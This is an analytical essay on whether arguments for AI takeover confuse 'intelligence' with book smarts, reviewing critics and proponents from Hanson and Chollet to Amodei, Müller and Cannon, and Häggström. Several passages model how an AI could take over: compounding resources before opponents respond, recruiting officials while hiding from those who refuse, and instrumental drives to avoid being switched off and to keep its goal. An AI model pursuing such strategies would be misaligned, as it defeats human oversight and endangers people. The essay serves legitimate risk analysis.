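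Even on a generous count, the broad meaning does not make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If the seven members had been equally skilled, and one of them was bound to win, each would have had a one-in-seven chance. His victory therefore counts for 2.8 bits, which is less than the gambler got at roulette. The broad meaning also requires success at many kinds of task, and his victory shows success at only one. Nobody knows whether he would have excelled at engineering or at running a shop.

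So Patel's argument works against a definition of intelligence that ignores resources, but not against one that takes them into account. He and his questioner are still right about how people picture superintelligence. Patel says they do not think of "Trump, but more so", although the corrected definition counts a gift for gathering supporters as part of intelligence.

For AI, the correction also raises the question of whether computing power is a resource or part of the mind. A reader who replied to Patel imagined an AI with a great physicist's grasp of abstractions and Trump's intuitive social understanding, running as thousands of cooperating copies. Each copy needs chips and electricity. If these are resources, the AI should be compared with a human organisation that has the same budget, and some of the AI's advantage is only wealth. If they are part of the mind, an AI becomes more intelligent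 whenever its owner buys more chips, and the definition includes wealth again. Yudkowsky treats computing operations as a resource. His opponents should probably accept this, though it oddly implies that an enormous machine could outthink everyone alive and still not be very intelligent for its size.

### Is "intelligence" just a word for success?

A definition of intelligence can separate it from wealth without explaining why one person achieves more than another. If Vera passes more bills than Walter with the same resources, saying that she is more competent only restates that fact.

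*The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), by a blogger who used the name XiXiDu, makes this complaint against proponents. It parodies the wording of an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky attacked "emergence" as a fake explanation. XiXiDu suggests removing "intelligence" from any sentence to see whether the meaning changes. One of his examples is the prediction that an AI will use superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. Without the word, the prediction is still that the AI will take over by inventing nanotechnology, and the reader has lost no information. Replacing the word with "magic" doesn't change what anyone should expect to happen either.

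One commenter replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, since it might have had a head start or the other animals might not have been trying. Similarly, someone who says that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent is denying that he won through greater numbers, better weapons or luck. A fuller explanation would describe the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain, but people often manage without one.

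This is a good reply if we can check which explanation is true. Another commenter noted that numbers and weapons are fairly easy to measure, but tactical ability is hard to measure without making generals fight repeatedly. Among generals of equal ability, one in sixteen will win four evenly matched battles in a row. If half of all generals had a gift that made them win every time, a general with four straight wins would be about 94 per cent likely to have it. If only one general in a hundred had the gift, the figure would be 14 per cent. Calling the winner a genius after the fourth battle therefore proves little, and a real test would be to predict the results of the next four.

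The same commenter described another way to define "intelligence", which is to describe a mind without mentioning its success. He imagined a duplicate Earth whose people can hold fifteen items in working memory instead of about seven, live to 140 and stay at school until they are 45. One of them arrives here at the age of 50. The visitor might take over the world, or might join a socialist rally that turns into a riot, appear briefly in the news after an arrest, and achieve nothing else. Both stories make sense because the definition of a large memory doesn't include getting one's way. If we had instead described the visitor as "superhumanly good at achieving goals", the second story would contradict the description.

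### Hanson's "betterness explosion"

Hanson made a related complaint in a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to improve himself and then the theory, and ends up ruling the world. Few people would worry about this, because there is no reason to expect that what makes a cup of tea better also makes a car better. Hanson thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a comprehensive theory of betterness. He allowed that such theories could exist but doubted they would add much power.

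A critic of the post answered that mental abilities may well share a common mechanism, unlike tea and cars. That seems right for abilities such as memory and learning. Someone who learned twice as fast would probably get better at chess, medicine and bargaining. But Hanson's comparison becomes fairer as the meaning of intelligence widens. Yudkowsky and Soares now include even marksmanship, and each such addition brings "intelligence" closer to meaning "whatever brains are good for".

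In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defends the concept of intelligence by comparing it with strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which is a short way of saying that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and gripping things. Nobody needs to believe in an essence of strength to say this, and the word is useful only because these abilities tend to go together. Mental abilities also go together. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

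The comparison answers the charge that "intelligence" is meaningless, and rightly makes the concept depend on evidence. But both parts of the SAT measure academic ability, so a correlation between them does not show whether the abilities that make up general competence go together. Alexander would need to show that people or machines that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at persuasion and strategy. He says his argument makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea but does not show that one will happen.

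Hanson had also given a more concrete version of his objection in the 2008 debate. As Sotala describes it, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another so well that the company will dominate most industries. Most people would not believe this claim. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build tools that would improve the human intellect. Engelbart's ideas had a lasting influence, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

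Yudkowsky answered that the benefit of improving a tool depends on how much the tool contributes to a team's performance. If it accounts for 5 per cent of the performance, making it 50 per cent better improves the team by 2.5 per cent, which may not be enough to discover the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25 per cent. Engelbart could help people to copy and paste, but he couldn't redesign the parts of their brains that think of good sentences. An AI that improved its own mind, Yudkowsky argued, would be improving the part that matters most to its performance.

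This explains why Engelbart's project stalled, and it defines "intelligence" as the factor that accounts for most of the performance. Hanson doubts that any single factor does. If most of a team's progress comes from thousands of insights made elsewhere, even a large improvement to its members' minds will have a small effect.

### What is true by definition

Some of what proponents say is true by definition. If intelligence means optimization power without any correction for resources, a mind with vastly more of it than humanity would get its way. But we can't infer from this whether such a mind will ever exist, just as we can't infer that there will be an unbeatable army from the fact that one would win every war.

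Proponents can also state the risk without using the word "intelligence". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm describe it as a self-improving AI becoming so much more powerful than humans that we could not stop it from achieving its goals. This description passes XiXiDu's test because it does not use intelligence to explain anything. But it also does not explain how the AI would become so powerful, which proponents still have to show.

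With the correction for resources, the argument rests on two empirical claims, either of which could be false. The first is that developers can build a system that would do far better than people with the same resources at many kinds of task, including political ones. The second is that this system would start with few resources and could turn them into many. It might begin with some computing time and a little money, but no political office or army.

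Suppose the system controls a million dollars and the people who would oppose it control a trillion. To match them, it has to increase its resources a million-fold relative to theirs, which takes about twenty doublings. Its opponents have twenty years to notice and respond if each doubling takes a year, but less than five months if each takes a week. The definition of intelligence doesn't determine which of these rates is closer to the truth.

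Companies and governments that find the system useful might give it money, authority and control of important equipment from the start. It would then need much less intelligence to take over, just as Walter needed less skill than Vera once he had a patron. The warning about takeover could therefore be correct even if the critics are right that intelligence is overrated.

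## Which critics does the "book smarts" reply answer?

Several well-known critics of the takeover argument have published their reasons, and their texts show whether they confuse intelligence with book smarts.

Three of the critics argue that intelligence gives less power than proponents think. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that people with extremely high IQs would take over the world if intelligence mattered as much as proponents believe. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). The writer Adam Elkus, in *AI Can’t Beat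 Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), accuses proponents of forgetting how hard it is to make other people cooperate.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun mainly object that an intelligent machine need not want power. Pinker said so briefly in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (Edge, 2015) and at more length in *We’re told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018). LeCun made the same argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019).

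One can test whether the "book smarts" reply answers an argument by replacing "intelligence" with "general competence" and seeing whether the argument still works. An argument that depends on academic ability will lose its evidence, because a brilliant professor may be quite ordinary at persuasion or strategy. But if the professor was only an illustration, the argument works just as well with a politician or a general.

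| Argument | Critic | With "general competence" instead |
|---|---|---|
| People with very high IQs do not take over the world | Chollet | Fails, because IQ does not measure general competence |
| Being intelligent does not help anyone get what they want from people | Elkus | Fails, because general competence includes this ability |
| Hawking cannot persuade a cat to get into a carrier | Cegłowski | Survives as a point about persuasion only |
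| Other people are unpredictable and obstructive | Elkus | Survives |
| Minds can do little without tools, factories and culture | Chollet, Cegłowski, Pinker | Unaffected, because it concerns resources |
| An intelligent machine need not want power | Pinker, LeCun, Cegłowski | Unaffected, because it concerns motive |

### People with very high IQs

Chollet comes closest to the mistake Yudkowsky describes. MIRI quotes him as arguing that if the brain were "the defining factor" in solving problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. They don't, so he concludes that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring "proportionally exceptional power".

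The restated argument is that we would expect people with exceptional general competence to take over the world, and they don't. IQ scores can't support this, because they don't identify the people with the most general competence. Chollet would need to use the most gifted politicians and generals as his examples instead. None of them took over the world, but some came to rule large countries, so they are weaker examples for his argument than people with very high IQs and ordinary careers.

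Yudkowsky could have used the "book smarts" reply here, but he hardly does. He comes nearest when he imagines a mind that has surpassed every human talent "and not just the mathy parts". Most of his answer is about scale. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the normal size, and it did not run ten thousand times faster. Nor, according to Yudkowsky, could Einstein have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each gene, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten. The ability then appears too rarely for natural selection to favour those genes. Yudkowsky infers that nearly everyone must share any complex mental machinery.

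This is a good reason to think that all humans share the same design, but they can still perform very differently. Einstein was vastly better at physics than most people. That supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it suggests that small changes to a brain can have large effects. It also supports Chollet's, because even a huge advantage in physics brought Einstein little political power.

Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning would not apply to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but it would be wrong to infer that no human can reach the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players within three days. No human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the champions. This refutes the general rule that Chollet seems to assume, that the best human performance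 shows what is possible for a machine. But AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million practice games in those three days, and a machine trying to take over the world could not practise on millions of real societies.

### Is any intelligence general?

Chollet objects more fundamentally that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". If he is right, there is no general competence either. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. LeCun also uses this theorem in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in which he calls human intelligence "very specialized".

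The theorem is true, but its average includes a great many worlds in which the past tells you nothing about the future. Yudkowsky explains why this matters by comparing ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which works as follows:

probability of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), after M heads and N tails

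Before the first toss, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67 per cent. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed forecast is the best possible, but Laplace's rule will be nearly as good after a couple of hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the rule's forecast will move towards 7 per cent, while the fixed forecast will stay at 73 per cent.

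A person is more general still. If the coin lands heads, tails, tails, over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third probability of heads, but a person notices the pattern and can then predict every toss. If the coin is fair, nobody can beat 50 per cent, and Laplace's rule does only slightly worse than someone who knew from the start that the coin was fair.

In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, so the theorem does not rule out general competence. But Yudkowsky's example is about prediction, not persuasion, and works such as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* question whether minds can be ranked on a single scale.

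### Tools and factories

Chollet's better argument is that human problem-solving ability lies mostly in books, computers and other collective tools, and that brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. This has little to do with IQ. Similarly, Cegłowski says that if Intel's best chip designers were stuck on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make chips again. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster processor for itself but still needs a factory, energy and imported materials to make one.

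Replacing "intelligence" with "general competence" makes no difference to these arguments. Castaways with excellent social and practical skills would still have no chip factory. Pinker also clearly means more than academic ability, because his list of what human minds are equipped to do includes winning friends and charming prospective mates.

Yudkowsky answers Chollet by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster. They have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress in AI might speed up 50-fold.

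This guess assumes that researchers spend very little time waiting for results. If they alternate between thinking and waiting, a fifty-fold gain means that thinking originally took 98 per cent of their time. If they originally spent half their time waiting, the gain would be slightly less than two-fold. Yudkowsky expects them to switch to smaller and quicker experiments, which would increase the gain. Even a two-fold gain would be significant, so Chollet's "never" is probably too strong. But Yudkowsky himself expects to lose 95 per cent of the thousand-fold increase, so the two men disagree about the size of the loss.

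Yudkowsky answers the problem of factories separately. He suggests that a machine able to work out which protein would fold into any desired shape could build its own molecular machinery, and would no longer need most of the human economy. Naam's objection would then apply only until the machine had built its first equipment. Nobody knows whether such machinery is feasible or how much laboratory work it would take.

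### Cats and emus

Cegłowski says that Hawking could spend his whole career studying cats and still not be able to talk one into a carrier. He chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI would also start without a body and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. For an AI with a body, he uses Einstein, who could try force but might struggle to overcome the cat.

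Both men are famous for academic ability, but Cegłowski's argument doesn't depend on that, since a great orator couldn't talk a cat into a carrier either. Cegłowski also considers social skill. His list of the six abilities that Bostrom thinks an AI would need includes social manipulation, and he jokes that a lazy AI might use its "hyperpersuasion" to get people to bring it brownies.

The example is flawed because general competence includes more than persuasion. Ordinary cat owners use a towel or some tuna, and Hawking could have asked an assistant. A machine also has many more ways to influence people than Hawking had to influence a cat, because people, unlike cats, can understand promises, threats and lies.

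Cegłowski suggests that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. This doubt was reasonable in 2016, but it is less plausible now that language models can imitate people better than people can imitate cats. The economics blogger Noah Smith says in a 2026 post on Noahpinion that the models "can reliably sound like a human being". Sounding like a person is still easier than predicting what one will do.

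Cegłowski's other animal example is the Emu War of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were damaging farms. The birds scattered and the army gave up. This example does not depend on academic ability, since the soldiers had weapons, vehicles and military training. But the emus' success did not last, as a bounty scheme paid hunters for more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934.

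The Australians could try again after failing because the emus could not work out the plan and stop it. A machine that tried to take over and failed would alert people who could change its software or cut off its electricity. So the example does show that greater competence may not bring success at the first attempt, and an AI might get only one attempt.

### Other people as an obstacle

Elkus comes close to the mistake when he says that "simply being intelligent" does not make us better at getting what we want from people. This claim contradicts itself if "intelligent" means "generally competent", because getting what we want from people is part of general competence. The "book smarts" reply answers this claim but not the rest of his essay.

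Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone, with a small group of advisers. Informants, spies and senior officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so Putin badly underestimated Ukrainian resistance. Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the difficulties a plan meets in the real world, and says other people are the greatest source of it.

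Putin is a politician and former spy, so his case can't be dismissed as one about academic ability. He had political skill and a state at his command, but he could not get an accurate report. His case is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because poor judgement was part of the problem. A more competent leader would have expected subordinates to lie and checked what they told him. But checking takes time, and he would have had to do it through other people who also had reasons to lie.

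Elkus also points out that public health agencies, despite their enormous collective knowledge, could not get the American public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Persuading people to wear masks should be much easier than conquering them. But the agencies needed most of the population to comply, while a plotter may need only a few accomplices. In the scenario Elkus criticises, the AI's plan could still work if most of the officials it approached refused to help.

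Suppose, for example, that an AI approaches 200 officials, and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing to help. It can expect four accomplices, and has about a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one. But if each of the other 196 has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will is also about 98 per cent. The AI would need to be good at choosing whom to approach, which takes social skill, and at hiding what it is from those who refuse.

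Elkus admits that his objections do not "decisively refute" takeover scenarios. He complains that only the humans in these scenarios meet friction, while the machines never have serious difficulty getting people to do what they want. This is a fair criticism of the stories, and it applies whatever kind of ability the machine has. But friction would also delay the governments trying to stop the machine, so the criticism does not show which side would win.

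### Wanting power

Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", which is close to the proponents' definition. His objection is that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Jet planes fly better than eagles, he says, but nobody worries that they will seize our cattle. He argues that natural selection is competitive and gave humans a desire to dominate rivals along with the ability to reason, but that engineers could build a machine that reasons without that desire.

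Zador and LeCun make much the same argument. They point out that orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and that females do not seek dominance. They think dominance-seeking among animals has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Being generally competent is not the same as wanting something, so neither definition of "intelligence" settles whether an AI would try to take over. Bostrom also accepts that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. These objections concern the third step of the takeover argument, in which the machine's aims conflict with human control, while the "book smarts" reply addresses the second.

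Proponents have a different reply for the third step, called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after being switched off. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi therefore has a reason to acquire computers and protect itself, even if it has no drive to dominate anyone. Readers discussing *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing any familiarity with this idea. The complaint seems fair for his 2018 article, which mostly argues against attributing a lust for power to AI, an assumption proponents do not need.

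But instrumental convergence assumes that the machine will keep pursuing its goal and will always find more resources useful. Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking and playing World of Warcraft. More money or influence would have done little for the roommate's goals. Whether a machine turns out more like the roommate or the pi calculator depends on how developers train it.

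Zador and LeCun do make two claims about ability in passing. They say that intelligence was "key to social dominance" among our primate ancestors, and so concede that it can bring power to those who want it. They also say that people who seek powerful positions are "rarely the smartest among us". That may be true of academic ability, but people who compete for high office are probably better than average at persuasion and strategy. The "book smarts" reply therefore answers the second claim, but their main argument doesn't depend on that claim.

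LeCun also argued, in a social media post that The Decoder reported when he was head of AI at Meta, that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. In the 2026 interview, he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he expects scientists to direct them as a professor directs doctoral students. Even if the machines are better at research, he says, "we will still be their boss".

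Professors can direct students who are cleverer than they are because the professors control the funding and the students want a degree. The arrangement would be less secure if the students were also much better at persuasion and strategy. Stalin's colleagues gave him an administrative job, and he used it to remove them. But Stalin wanted power, which LeCun expects machines not to want. LeCun's confidence that we will remain in charge therefore depends on developers being able to control what machines want.

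### New versions of the argument

Critics still say that intelligence is overrated, even after AI systems became much more capable. Patel's 2026 essay is one example, and Smith quotes another from Clifford Sosin, who says that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "incremental". Sosin suggests talking for an hour to Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, and then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. He expects the answer to be Fable 5, yet there has been no explosion.

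The "book smarts" reply works better against Sosin than against most of the earlier critics. An hour of conversation can show that a machine knows a great deal and reasons well, but not that it could build a political movement or run a company for a year. If it lacks those abilities, it is not a superintelligence in the proponents' sense, and its modest effect on the world is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

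Chollet's argument no longer relies on people with high IQs. In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit, presumably meaning how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where beyond some point there is little left to improve. He thinks clever people are not quite at the limit. He counts speed and memory as separate advantages and says humans can get most of these advantages from external tools.

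Intelligence in Chollet's sense differs from both academic ability and general competence. A machine could be no more intelligent than a person in this sense and still have far more general competence, because it thinks faster and forgets nothing. So even if Chollet is right about the limit, his argument against takeover depends on whether people with good tools could keep up. Smith doubts they could, because people have to explain what they know to one another, while a computer can work with patterns too complex for anyone to explain.

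Yudkowsky and Soares's book has prompted the same dispute. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says they linger on the claim that the smartest entity around would have many ways to do what no human had dreamed possible. One reader objected in the comments that some gaps in intelligence make a big difference while others just as large do not, so proponents need a specific argument about the gap between superintelligence and humans. Another replied that the gaps between humans are quite small, yet more intelligent people still tend to get more of what they want.

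The objection works equally well if "intelligence" means "general competence", and it resembles the doubt Davis raised in 2014. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania similarly refers to his own argument that intelligence has diminishing returns.

Some critics also try to explain why proponents hold their view. Smith suspects that many intelligent people assume the quality that made them stand out is "the fundamental stuff of the Universe", and Elkus says the idea of frictionless intelligence appeals to nerds. Like Yudkowsky's account of his opponents, these explanations may be right about some people, but they are not evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

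## Do proponents keep to the broad meaning themselves?

Proponents who give the "book smarts" reply want critics to stop picturing a professor. Yet many people who expect AI to become transformative or dangerous compare it to a professor. Few individuals contradict themselves, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave the reply, while the heads of AI companies make most of the comparisons. But critics hear from both groups, and the companies have the larger audience.

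### Nobel laureates and statesmen

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is about the good that such a system could do. One of the properties he uses to define it is that, "in terms of pure intelligence", it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He does not name politics, so he evidently does not have in mind the Peace Prize, which politicians often win.

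Practical and social skills come later in the list. The AI can do anything a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials and giving people directions, and do it better than the most capable humans. It can also work on its own for weeks. The machine as a whole is therefore generally competent, but Amodei puts science under "pure intelligence" and dealing with people under a separate heading, as the critics would.

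His footnotes leave it unclear which meaning he intends. In one, he defines intelligence as a general problem-solving capability that applies across diverse domains, which is close to the broad meaning. In another, he calls the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) imprecise and says he prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering".

The narrow wording does little to weaken most of the 2024 essay. One of Amodei's main predictions is that AI will speed up biology, which requires AI to be better at biology but not at diplomacy.

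In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which covers the dangers of AI, Amodei repeats the definition and then asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". The definition didn't mention statesmen. This imagined country later works on "relationship building, and statecraft" as well as on software and cyber operations, and Amodei gives it "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He therefore includes political skill where the takeover argument depends on it, but he doesn't explain why a machine that beats Nobel laureates at biology would also beat statesmen at politics.

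Journalists who summarised the essay kept its reference to Nobel laureates. Fortune (2026) described a country with "the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained the phrase as machines with "Nobel Prize-winning genius" in sectors such as chemistry and engineering. Neither description mentions statesmen. Two news reports are a small sample, but both were conveying Amodei's view, not arguing against it. If sympathetic readers take "country of geniuses" to mean a large number of scientists, it is understandable that critics do the same.

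### IQ points and doctorates

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described AI's progress in terms of IQ, the measure Yudkowsky warned against. Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* quotes him as saying that "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ". He added that this was not scientifically accurate and was "just a vibe", so it is fair to treat the remark as shorthand.

A literal IQ score for an AI would soon stop making sense, because IQ ranks people against other people. If scores follow the bell curve exactly, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the average. At seven, the figure is about one in 780 billion, which is more people than have ever lived. An AI that began at the average and gained one standard deviation a year would leave the human scale within seven years, and its score would then mean as little as the IQ of 6,455 that Bostrom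 imagined.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, as quoted by TIME, is much broader than IQ: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That covers selling, managing and negotiating as well as research. Altman seems to use "smart" more narrowly. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, and that he could imagine AI doing 30 to 40 per cent of today's economic tasks in the not very distant future. If he had meant that the model was more generally competent than he was, it could already have taken over running OpenAI.

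The phrase "PhD-level" has the same ambiguity. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert on any subject. A student has to choose a feasible question, persist for years and keep a supervisor's support to earn a doctorate, but a model can be called PhD-level for answering a specialist's questions, which is the most academic part of the specialist's work.

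Research skill is sometimes the right thing to measure, as when the argument is about how fast research would go. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, expresses AI progress as rank among human research scientists. Moving from the thousandth-best scientist in a field to the hundredth-best is a tenfold improvement in rank. The post describes a hypothetical AI that is six such steps beyond the best human in typical research fields, and seven in AI research, with 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed. Concluding that this AI could also take over the world requires a further premise, such as Bostrom's prediction that an AI good at improving itself would develop the skills it lacked.

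### Scoring AI with psychologists' tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrow meaning most carefully. Several well-known proponents co-wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues measure these abilities with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of these into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

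| Broad ability | Examples of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, theory of mind | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Recalling and reordering digits | 2% | 4% |
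| Storing long-term memories | Learning and retaining a story | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Producing ideas, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The list covers more than an exam would. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but nothing for storing new long-term memories, an ability anyone running a long campaign would need. Still, the list leaves out most of what proponents include when they answer critics. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, shares 10 per cent of the score with four other kinds of reasoning. An AI could fail every test of planning and theory of mind and still score more than 90 per cent.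 The list gives no credit for persuading people, although it does for keeping a musical beat. Politics is tested as a subject of knowledge, with sample questions such as one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 assessment of rival definitions of AGI, points out that this definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether good performance in response to prompts is enough. A machine that did only what it was asked could presumably still get a high score.

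Hendrycks and colleagues are open about most of these limits. They say they are defining human-level AI, not an AI with the combined skills of all educated people, and that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. They also exclude motor skills, because they want to measure the mind, not its "actuators or sensors", but Yudkowsky and Soares count a soldier's aim as part of intelligence. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who learned the word "intelligence" from Hendrycks and colleagues would reasonably object when Yudkowsky and Soares used it for marksmanship and oratory. Hendrycks and colleagues do not change the meaning partway through an argument, because they do not argue in the paper that a score of 100 per cent would make takeover possible.

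### Müller and Cannon's objection

Two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology have argued that the takeover argument itself changes the meaning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. (They call this the singularity claim.)
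2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.)
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which is what humans have, only more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that something else has supplied. With the meanings written out, the argument becomes:

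1. An AI with far more *general* intelligence than humans is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept that general intelligence may include instrumental intelligence. But then the second premise covers only the instrumental part, and the rest of the machine's intelligence might affect which goals it keeps, so the conclusion no longer follows.

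They distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence, which adds the ability to reflect on one's own goals and give up bad ones. This differs from the distinction between academic ability and general competence, because one of their examples of an instrumental definition is Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, a standard statement of general competence. A proponent could therefore answer every critic who takes intelligence to mean academic ability and still face this objection.

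Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. Suppose that meaning is general intelligence. Humans can assess their goals on ethical grounds and change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was pointless. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

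If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim faces a problem. The game-playing program AlphaZero is far better than any human at chess and Go, but it is not dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess computer would have to recognise that electricity, its own survival and its opponents' psychology all affect its results. Müller and Cannon describe this as stepping outside the "frame" of the game. They see no reason why a machine that could step that far outside would not also ask whether chess was worth winning, since the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary".

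They illustrate the difference with two kinds of soldier. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example doesn't help them as much as they suggest. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, and she never asks whether her side deserves to win. She revises her means flexibly while her final goal stays the same, which is what proponents fear a machine would do.

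### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

He considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and asks what would happen if something prompted it to wonder whether preserving ecosystems was a better goal. The AI would compare the two by how many paperclips each would produce, because it hasn't changed its goal yet. It would nearly always find that keeping its goal produces more, so it can reflect on its goal perfectly well without changing it.

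Häggström describes one exception. He imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the machine, along with every paperclip the more powerful AI can find, unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The machine agrees for the sake of the paperclips.

Müller and Cannon listed thoughts that a hugely improved Go program would supposedly have, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and thoughts it would supposedly not have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that the machine could consider any of these thoughts, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones. A cleverer mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means games of Go won, the thought that killing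 all humans has negative utility is false when the number of wins stays the same.

This answer depends on what "utility" means, but Häggström has a better one for moral claims whose meaning doesn't depend on the machine's goal. He says the machine could easily work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, and that its likely response would be "so what". General competence practically requires a machine to understand people's moral views, but not to share them. To persuade people, it has to know what they consider cruel, unfair or dishonest, just as a successful fraudster has to understand what a promise means to his victims.

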